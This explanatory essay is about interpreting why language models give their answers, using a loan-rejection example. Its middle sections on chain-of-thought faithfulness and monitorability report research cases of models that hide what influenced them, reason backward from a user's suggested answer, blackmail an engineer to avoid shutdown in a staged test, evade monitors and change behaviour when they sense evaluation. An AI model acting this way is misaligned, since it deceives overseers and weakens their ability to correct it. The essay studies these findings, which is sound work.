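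Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a better way to use attention weights. In one of their examples, a model answers a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head gives high weight to the distances 27, 21 and 25 in the match report, while two others give high weight to seemingly unrelated words. Their method, AT2, deletes random parts of many training prompts and learns how well each head's attention predicts the effect on the model's output. For a new prompt, it only has to combine the attention weights. The results are about as accurate as those of methods that delete text afresh for every answer, and take several times less computation. Both AT2 and integrated gradients need access to the model's internals.

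### What the scores fail to show

An attribution can look convincing even when it depends little on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this for image classifiers, where the scores form a picture that highlights the important pixels. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the picture changed. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its pictures with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

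Plain gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Its pictures stayed the same when the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised much of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost at once.

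These tests changed how researchers evaluate attribution, but their results for individual methods were less conclusive than they seemed. When *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the tests on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed.

A theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, sets a more general limit on methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if, when one model's output is the sum of two others', its scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the class of models is moderately flexible, as neural networks easily are, and that inputs can take more than a few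 values.

Under these conditions, a person who sees only the scores may do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves near the actual input. This is a worst case, so the scores can still be informative for many models, but a person can't tell from the scores alone whether a given model is one of them.

For example, suppose a model's output depends only on the number of missed payments, and the probability of "rejected" is 0.05 for none and 0.33 for two. With no missed payments as the baseline, any complete method must give the two missed payments a score of 0.28, the difference between those probabilities. Clearing one payment might lower the probability to 0.10 in one such model and, oddly, raise it to 0.40 in another. The score is 0.28 for both models, so it doesn't help an applicant who can afford to clear one payment before reapplying.

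The bank can answer that applicant by changing "two payments" to "one payment" and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once someone has specified the question, repeatedly running the model can outperform many more complex attribution methods. Leave-one-out already works this way for one narrow question, and the theorem doesn't cover it because it isn't complete.

### Holding the random draw fixed

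Suppose the bank sees only the words the model outputs. It removes the missed payments from the prompt, runs it again and gets "approved". The removal may not have caused the change, because rerunning the original prompt with a new random draw would also have produced something other than "rejected" 67% of the time.

Reusing the random number from the log, 0.71, is an obvious remedy, but the result then depends on the order in which the software lists the words. If the probabilities without the missed payments are 0.79 for "approved", 0.10 for "rejected" and 0.11 for "reviewed", 0.71 now falls in the range for "approved". If the software had listed "rejected" first and "reviewed" second, and drawn 0.15, the original answer would still have been "rejected", but the edited prompt would have given "reviewed".

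Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use a way of sampling that doesn't depend on the order. The program adds a separate random number, or noise, to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise follows a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, the tokens win with exactly their softmax probabilities. The method then works backwards from an existing text:

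1. Run the original model on the text and record the logits for the whole vocabulary at each position.
2. Draw a total for the token that actually appeared, from a Gumbel distribution centred on the logarithm of the softmax denominator. In the loan example this is ln 13.52, or about 2.60.
3. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution centred on its own logit, and keep it below the winner's total.
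4. Subtract the logits from the totals. The remainders are noise values that could have produced the observed text.
5. Make the change to the model or prompt, compute the new logits, add the same noise and pick the highest total. Repeat this for each token, with fresh noise once the new text outruns the old one.

(Strictly, the "centre" here is the curve's peak.) One possible set of draws for the loan answer looks like this:

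| | approved | rejected | reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Inferred noise | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Original total | 2.4 | **3.0** | 1.1 |
| Logit without the missed payments | 2.5 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| New total | **2.9** | 1.93 | 1.1 |

With this noise, the applicant would have got "approved". Other noise values also fit the original answer, so the analyst should repeat the procedure many times. The answer would remain "rejected" in about 30% of the repetitions, compared with 10% if the analyst ran the edited prompt with fresh noise. Using fresh noise would therefore overstate how decisive the missed payments were for this answer.

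Ravfogel and colleagues mainly used the method to look for side effects of editing a model. They altered GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new versions mentioned Rome, and the edit also changed unrelated details. In one sentence, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe a parallel study by Ivi Chatzi and colleagues that changed the prompt instead of the model, for example by renaming the hero of a story.

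The method needs logits for the whole vocabulary, which an operator has and a customer usually lacks. It also assumes a particular sampling procedure, and procedures that produce identical probabilities can still disagree about what a particular run would have produced after a change. Ravfogel and colleagues prefer Gumbel noise partly because it prevents arbitrary switches, since the answer can change only to a word whose probability has risen by a larger factor than the original word's. They acknowledge that other procedures have this property too. The effect of an edit on the probabilities doesn't depend on the choice of procedure, and at temperature zero the problem disappears.

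### Long prompts and retrieved documents

Many assistants search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering. A person checking the answer may want to know which passage it came from, but testing every combination of sentences to find out would take far too long.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) separates two meanings of "source". A source can be a passage that supports a statement, as a footnote does, or a passage that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence caused the claim even though no passage supports it.

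ContextCite looks for the sentences that caused an answer by deleting a random selection of sentences, recording the probability of the original answer, and repeating this with other selections. It then fits a formula with one weight per sentence to predict the log-odds of the answer from the sentences that remain. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for 98 sentences, and two sentences accounted for most of the answer. ContextCite needs the probability of the answer but no activations.

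If the model learned a fact in training, deleting that fact from the prompt may not change the output, just as when another sentence in the prompt repeats it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested the effect of prior learning by training three models further on cybersecurity documents and comparing how four attribution methods ranked the same passages before and after. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. A low attribution score could mean that a passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content. When the methods were adapted to tell passages the model had trained on from new ones, the best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

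Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed a value in the retrieved passages, typically a date, to a false one instead of deleting it, then asked the question again. If the model repeated the true value, which was no longer in the passages, it must have relied on memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of testable claims, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims still carried a citation to a passage that contradicted them.

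The rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the date was off by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200, perhaps because an absurd date is easier to reject. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, output both the false date and the true one, along with an objection to the source. All six models are small and date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

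Abbas and colleagues also looked for a way to detect when the model relied on memory without editing the passages. Leave-one-out did only slightly better than chance. Comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed word with and without the passages worked better, but not well enough to flag individual claims. The comparison measures "what the model knew rather than what it used", and a model can have a date in memory and still copy it from a passage.

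Attribution is also harder in long conversations, where a chatbot may summarise a document early on and rely on the summary later. *Tokengeist* (2026) warns that an attribution method can then point to the summary and miss the document behind it. To reach the document, an analyst must explain both the summary and any earlier text it drew on.

### What is still unknown about a sentence that mattered

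Even if careful tests confirm that the missed payments raised the probability of "rejected", the bank does not know why. Training may have linked missed payments to the risk of default, or only the word "missed" to refusals. Deleting the sentence gives a score of 0.23 in either case, but further edits can help narrow down the explanation. If "missed two appointments" raises the probability almost as much, the model is probably reacting to the word "missed".

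A fact can also affect the model without being informative about the applicant on its own. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the thing a model predicts but help it correct another input. For example, the date on a loan file might be unrelated to default but help a model adjust an old salary for inflation. Shapley values and integrated gradients can both give the date a substantial score, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the bank treats some dates as a sign of risk.

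In the loan example, the stable job lowers the probability of "rejected" by 0.10 when the file doesn't mention missed payments and by 0.27 when it does. Part of the difference comes from the scale, since a probability of 0.20 cannot fall by 0.27. In log-odds the two effects are closer, at 0.81 and 1.11, but the job still has a larger effect when the file mentions missed payments. The network may treat a steady income as making up for a poor payment record, or the two phrases may interact for reasons that have little to do with lending. More edits to the prompt could show when the interaction appears, but not which steps inside the network produce it.

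## Can the model be asked why it answered as it did?

Anyone can ask a chatbot for its reasons, and it will nearly always give some. The reply may be accurate, or it may be a plausible story that has little to do with the computation. Researchers have tested three kinds of self-report, with different results for each:

- The chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its answer.
- A justification is a reason that the model gives after its answer.
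- A report on internal states describes the model's own activations, for example by stating that a particular idea was present in them.

In the loan example, a chain of thought could have changed the decision, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. A justification written after the decision can't change it, but could still be accurate, since the attention layers can draw on the vectors at earlier positions, including the one that produced "rejected". However, the model cannot access the random number, 0.71, because the sampling software never passes it to the network.

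Customers can always ask the model to justify its answer, but many providers show them only a summary of its chain of thought. The operator of an open-weight model can read the full chain of thought.

### How a model explained a sum

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools.

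The researchers had also examined the activations with an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to an output. They found no carrying. One group of features estimated the sum as roughly 92. Another computed only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

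The same table features were active when the model predicted the year 1995 in a journal citation, a task that required a similar sum. The researchers replaced them with the features for two numbers ending in 9, and the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the features supply the last digit. An attribution graph leaves out part of the computation, so it can't completely rule out that the model carried a 1 somewhere else. But the experiment shows that the table features affected the result, and the model's explanation didn't mention them.

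Training accounts for the mismatch fairly well. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but it learned to add through many small changes to its weights, which reinforced whatever method gave good predictions. Nothing in training forced the explanation to match the method the model uses.

The model's account justifies 95 well, and a pupil could use it to check the answer, but it is a confabulation as a description of what the model did. The chatbot's remark about missed payments and the risk of default could be the same kind of reply, though we can't tell from one sum how often this happens.

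### Reasoning written before the answer

If the researchers had asked the model to show its working before answering, it would probably have written down the carried 1 and then used it. In that case, the schoolbook method would have been at least part of how it reached 95. But a model can also write steps that it doesn't follow.

The same Anthropic researchers found an example in a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude 3.5 Haiku can't calculate directly. The user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. (The cosine is about 0.755, with the angle in radians.) The attribution graph showed that the model had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, although it wrote the steps as if it had calculated the cosine first. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning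 ended at those answers instead. In a comparison problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it reached the correct result whatever the user suggested.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models leave out an influence of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were improper, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access to a computer system. The researchers then took the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint had probably caused the switch, and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

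On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For the improper hints, the rates were 20% and 29%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. Rewarding a model for correct answers made it acknowledge hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. Both models date from early 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to how often current models acknowledge hints.

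The hints in the experiment were also easy to leave out of the chain of thought. A model needs no written steps to copy an answer from a professor, so the hint can take effect inside the network without appearing in the text. Later in 2025, the evaluation group METR repeated the experiment with hints that took work to use, such as a calculation that yields the answer. In this version, the chains of thought almost always revealed the hint, even when they didn't explicitly state that the model had relied on it.

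### Testing one sentence at a time

Reading a chain of thought doesn't show which sentences affected the answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025), by Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar and colleagues, describes a way to test a sentence's effect, similar to removing a fact from the prompt. The analyst stops the model just before the sentence, has it write a new one and continue to an answer, and repeats this about a hundred times. The analyst then compares these answers with those the model gives when the original sentence stays.

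Suppose the bank's model writes the following three sentences before it rejects the applicant. (All the figures are invented.)

| Sentence | Rejections if the sentence stays | Rejections if a different idea replaces it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The file lists two missed payments and a stable job." | 38% | 36% | 2 points |
| "A poor payment record outweighs a good job." | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
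| "The bank must also be fair to its other customers." | 81% | 79% | 2 points |

To get the figures for the middle sentence, the analyst keeps it and has the model finish 100 times, and 80 of these runs end in rejection. The analyst then has the model rewrite the sentence and finish from there, again 100 times. In 30 of these runs, the new sentence expresses the same idea in other words, perhaps "Missed payments matter more than employment". These runs don't show what happens without the idea, so the analyst leaves them out. Of the other 70 runs, 14 end in rejection, which is 20%.

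The difference of 60 points has a standard error of about 6, so the middle sentence clearly mattered. The effects of the other two sentences are too small to distinguish from chance. The model would have decided much the same without the remark about fairness, even though that remark may sound like a reason for the decision.

Bogdan and colleagues mostly studied mathematics problems. In one, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was about to answer 20, because each of the five digits normally takes four binary digits. Then it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal and check. That sentence had a large effect and led to the correct answer of 19 (the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count). Across many problems, sentences that planned the next step or reconsidered an earlier one usually had a larger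 effect than sentences that carried out a calculation.

Replacing a sentence once may not be enough, because the model can return to the same idea later. *Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up from several of the same researchers, therefore repeats the resampling until the idea no longer reappears. The researchers applied this method to a staged scenario in which a model learns that it will be shut down and may blackmail an engineer to prevent it. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail, although they looked like the obvious motive.

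The follow-up also helps to explain why a chain of thought can leave out a hint that influenced the answer. The researchers took the opening sentences of a chain of thought written with a hint, put them after a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue. The more sentences they carried over, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The hint had shifted many small choices, such as which option to consider next, without any single sentence revealing it.

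Resampling takes a lot of computation, since a chain of 40 sentences needs about 4,000 continuations. It also requires starting the model in the middle of its reasoning, which many customers can't do. And it doesn't explain why the model wrote the decisive sentence. The bank would know that "A poor payment record outweighs a good job" led to the rejection, but not what in the network or its training produced that sentence.

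### When the reasoning has to be on the page

People who supervise AI systems often don't need a chain of thought to be completely faithful. They want to know whether a model is doing something harmful, and a chain of thought can reveal this even if it misdescribes some steps. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that an observer can detect such behavior. The observer is usually a second language model that reads the first one's reasoning, its actions or both.

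*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from most of the leading AI companies, argues for reading a model's written reasoning. A transformer can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence for a single token, because information passes through each layer once. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results, which its first layers can pick up at the next token. Part of the work then appears in the text, where a monitor has a chance to see it. The paper calls this opportunity fragile, since later models might need the text less.

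Tests with the models of the time supported the argument. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only the model's actions, and longer chains usually revealed more. Depending on the test, monitors had to work out whether a change to the prompt influenced the answer, how the model solved a problem, or whether the result had some property, such as hidden sabotage.

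The argument from necessity gives the bank little reason to trust the model's written reasoning. A model can weigh two missed payments against a stable job in a single pass, so whatever it writes beforehand may be accurate but doesn't have to be. A chain of thought deserves more trust when the model has to reconcile forty pages of accounts, because it probably can't do that without writing things down.

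### Monitorability in late 2026

How much a model can do without writing out its reasoning has become a central question. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. In the technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

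*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports the results of a test in which AISI had models solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. AISI rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best model tested earlier had reached about 6. These times are estimates, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes AISI's concern that an earlier estimate for Astra may have been too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. Even a much smaller increase would weaken the argument from necessity, because fewer tasks would require written steps.

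A model can also undermine monitoring by controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Researchers measure this ability, called controllability, with tests such as telling a model to keep certain content out of its reasoning and checking whether it does. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at this, and found it reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it either. That reassurance no longer held once Astra was released in September. When its chain of thought ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases. Two earlier models did so far less often, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%.

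AISI found that recent models still struggle to keep content out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. Its tests also explicitly told models to leave content out, so the results don't show how often models do this without being told to.

Some models seem to adapt to having their reasoning read. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. When OpenAI told its agents that a monitor was watching, they wrote noticeably less reasoning. A chain of thought written for a reader starts to resemble a justification, even though it comes before the answer.

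The text still has some value. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra encodes hidden reasoning in innocent-looking text. In one OpenAI test, Astra had to solve a secret mathematics problem alongside its official task. It could do both, but a monitor that read its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. OpenAI did observe some evasion, mostly in tests that instructed the model to evade, and mostly on tasks that took little reasoning.

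The likely causes of unwritten reasoning will be hard to avoid. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links a model's ability to reason without writing to its perplexity, a measure, taken after the first and largest stage of training, of how well it predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average penalty per token. An average penalty of 1.1 gives a perplexity of about 3, as if the model were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Developers work hard to lower perplexity, and as it falls, models can do more without written steps. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks all leading companies to publish how perplexity relates to this ability in their models.

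OpenAI's researchers also found that some changes in architecture improve unwritten reasoning. For example, a model could run the same layers several times before each token, which allows more steps in one pass. Training on text written by other models can make reasoning easier to control, and so can reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. This complicates the March result, in which controllability fell with more training after the initial stage. OpenAI's researchers regard the measures of unwritten reasoning and controllability as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve.

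Training may also be able to make a model's reasoning more revealing. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, one because it had learned to write very short chains, one because it had learned to get past a monitor, and one because of documents added to its training. Monitorability improved in all three. The method doesn't use a monitor during training, so it avoids the risk that the model learns to fool one. However, the reward doesn't ensure that the chain of thought explains the output, because a text can be highly informative about an answer without having caused it, just as a weather forecast is informative about rain. Bakker and Anwar did find that the reasoning became more relevant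 to the final answer, which suggests that the training did more than make the reasoning a better predictor of the output.

### Reports on internal states

A model's remarks about its own activations are hard to check because an invented report can sound exactly like a real one. Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by putting a known state into the model and then asking the model about it. Anthropic first published the experiments in October 2025.

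To prepare the test, Lindsey recorded the model's activations for a concept, such as "oceans", and subtracted typical activations for other words. The difference is a vector that stands for the concept. While the model answered a question about whether it noticed an injected thought, the software added this vector to the residual stream:

new vector = old vector + strength × concept vector.

A trial counted as a success if the model reported noticing something and then named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. They usually didn't report weak injections, and strong ones made their answers confused. The false alarm rate matters just as much, because a model that always reported noticing something would be right whenever there was an injection. Opus 4.1 gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

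A 20% success rate would be useless in a measuring instrument, but it is hard to dismiss as luck when the model has so many concepts to choose from. Lindsey also checked whether the injection simply disturbs the model enough to make it say "yes" more often. On unrelated questions whose right answer is "no", the injections didn't produce a general tendency to agree. Such a tendency also wouldn't explain how the model names the concept.

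Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the question the loan applicant would ask. The researchers asked the model for the first word that came to mind after a sentence about a crooked painting, but put the word "bread" into its answer themselves. When they asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. They then repeated the test but added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared. The model now accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes invented a reason for it, such as a story it had been thinking about. It had apparently consulted its earlier activations to decide whether it had intended the word, so its answer wasn't entirely invented, but the reason it gave was false. A model with some access to its internal states can therefore still make up part of its explanation.

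Later experiments support the basic finding but also narrow it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across many differently worded prompts. The ability was strongest when the model played the assistant character that developers train into it after the initial stage, and the researchers attribute it largely to that later training. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) showed that direct training can also produce the ability, enabling a model with only 7 billion parameters to name injected concepts that had not appeared in its training.

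Researchers who repeated the original experiment on large open-weight models found that detecting an injection and identifying it are separate abilities. The models could often detect that something was unusual but could not identify it, and they then tended to guess a common, concrete word such as "apple". This makes their reports a poor basis for explaining a decision, because an explanation depends on getting the content right.

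Models can also fail to report what they detect. In the experiments for *Latent Introspection*, a model's answers denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier text. But a tool that reads the middle layers as if they were the last one showed clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI works, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Identifying the concept remained difficult. There were nine possible concepts, so a perfect report would carry about 3.17 bits of information if all were equally common. The model's responses carried 1.05 bits, up from 0.62 without the added information in the prompt. A test without that information could therefore have led researchers to conclude that the model couldn't detect injections.

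Noticing an implanted idea is still far from explaining an answer. Even a model that reliably reported "the idea of risk is active" would leave out whether that idea raised the score for "rejected". (The translation programs on Neuronpedia bypass self-report altogether.)

### People misreport their reasons too

People also give confident but mistaken accounts of why they did something. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. 40% of them chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had played a part.

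This suggests that demanding perfect self-knowledge from a language model would be unfair, but it doesn't make the model's reports any more reliable. We don't settle important questions about people using only their own accounts either. If an employee turns down an applicant and an auditor suspects bias, the auditor will check other files to see whether similar applicants fared differently.

Nisbett and Wilson's explanation of the errors also fits the addition case fairly well. They argued that people often work out their reasons from general ideas about what causes what, instead of observing their own thinking. As evidence, they cited studies in which outsiders, given only a description of the situation, guessed the same reasons that participants gave. In one study, participants judged a job applicant from a file and then rated how much each fact had influenced them. Their ratings closely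 matched the outsiders' guesses and were mostly wrong. Participants were accurate about what had affected their judgement of the applicant's intelligence, but so were the outsiders.

An investigator can run the same comparison on a language model. If a second model sees only the loan file and the word "rejected", and gives the same reasons as the model that wrote that word, the original model's explanation is not evidence that it has special knowledge of itself. The explanation may still be correct, as the outsiders were about intelligence.

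A model's account of its own reasoning is riskier to trust than a person's in one respect. When a colleague explains a decision using general ideas about how people think, those ideas are at least about the right kind of mind. Claude 3.5 Haiku described how a person adds, because it had learned its explanations from people, but it used a different method itself. We have much less reason to expect general ideas about human reasoning to fit a network than to fit a colleague.

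A model's explanation is easier to test than a person's. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare many shoppers to discover the effect of position, because a shopper's first choice could influence a second. The bank can test its chatbot's stated reason by rerunning the model with the missed payments removed from the input. It can also swap the order of the two facts to see whether order affects the answer, which a chatbot is unlikely to mention as a reason.

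## Why can the reasons not be read off the weights?

A dense model uses all its weights for every token and does about two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. With 30 billion weights, that makes about 60 billion operations per token and 30 trillion for a 500-token answer. A person who checked one operation per second without stopping would need roughly 950,000 years.

Scale is only part of the difficulty. A bank's ordinary payment software also runs through billions of operations, but a programmer can usually find out why it refused a transfer because people wrote it in named parts. Training a neural network doesn't produce named parts. It adjusts each weight in whichever direction reduces the network's error, whether or not this keeps each function in one part of the network.

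In an informal 2022 note, Chris Olah compared a neural network's weights to a compiled program. Olah helped found mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network's parts produce its behaviour. Compiling turns a programmer's text into machine instructions and usually drops the names and comments, though people do manage to reverse engineer the result. In Olah's table of parallels, the network's architecture corresponds to the processor, its activations to the program's memory, and a "neuron / feature direction" to a variable. The analogy gets harder to use at this last parallel, because an engineer who takes a program apart knows what a memory location is, while researchers still disagree about which unit of a network to look at.

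### Neurons with several jobs

The neuron is the obvious unit to examine. Each feedforward layer contains thousands of them. A neuron uses its own weights to compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, then passes the sum through a simple function to get its activation. It multiplies its own fixed vector by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream. If every neuron had only one role, engineers could label each neuron once and use the labels to explain any answer.

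Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, and researchers call them polysemantic. A famous one in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons matching one clean feature seem to be rare in large language models.

A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer has missed what its inputs have in common. A forum discussion of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. Entropy rises in many situations, such as when two gases mix, so someone who had never heard of it might conclude that a neuron tracking it responded to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a similar case in Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron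 is active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both it makes the word "John" more likely.

### How three features fit into two neurons

Superposition is the best-known explanation for neurons that really do respond to unrelated things. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap.

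Elhage and colleagues studied this in very small networks. Their model receives a list of feature strengths x, squeezes it into a shorter vector h = Wx, and tries to recover the original list as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W holds one direction per feature, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.

In a simplified model where activations may be negative, two neurons might have to represent three features: "missed payments", "chickens" and "French text". The two activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and each feature is a direction in that plane. The best arrangement spaces the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the products.

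| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for missed payments | Reading for chickens | Reading for French text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chickens | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments and chickens | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the ReLU turns 1, −0.5, −0.5 into 1, 0, 0, which is exactly right. When two are active, it gives 0.5, 0.5, 0, which is the right pair at half strength. When all three are active, the directions cancel out, and the output is the same as for a text with none of them.

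These errors matter little if the features are rare. If three features are each active in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 3 texts out of 10,000. If each is active half the time, this happens in half of all texts. Elhage and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this arithmetic. When features were always active, their networks stored only as many as they had dimensions and dropped the less important ones. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, with some interference.

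Neuron 1 rises for missed payments and falls for both chickens and French text. Any weight connecting it to a later layer affects all three subjects, so no single label fits that weight. Real models have vectors with thousands of numbers, and a space that large can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition happens in small networks with artificial data, but warned that it was very unclear how far this carried over to real networks.

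### One job spread over many parts

Researchers also find the reverse problem, where many parts of a network share one job. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They also found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact spread across many neurons may still be readable.

Backup components make the weights harder to interpret because they become active only when other components stop working. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads copied the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers disabled those heads, other heads that had contributed little before did much of the copying.

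Suppose one head in the bank's model raises the logit of "rejected" by 0.8. An engineer switches it off, and a backup head that had added nothing now adds 0.6. The logit falls by only 0.2, so the engineer concludes that the first head hardly mattered. The engineer could avoid this mistake by holding the other heads' outputs at their original values during the test. This would measure the first head's direct contribution, but it would put the network in a state it would not normally reach.

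### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap in the neurons, a second network might be able to separate them again. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this in two steps. It takes a vector of activations x and computes a much longer list of feature activations f, then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The usual training loss is

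‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, so the SAE learns to describe each vector with only a few of them, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction, since the SAE could otherwise lower the second term by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. After training, a language model usually writes a label for each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

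In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and extracted millions of features. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to photographs of it. When the researchers forced this feature to a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers. The feature therefore influenced the output in a way that matched what it responded to.

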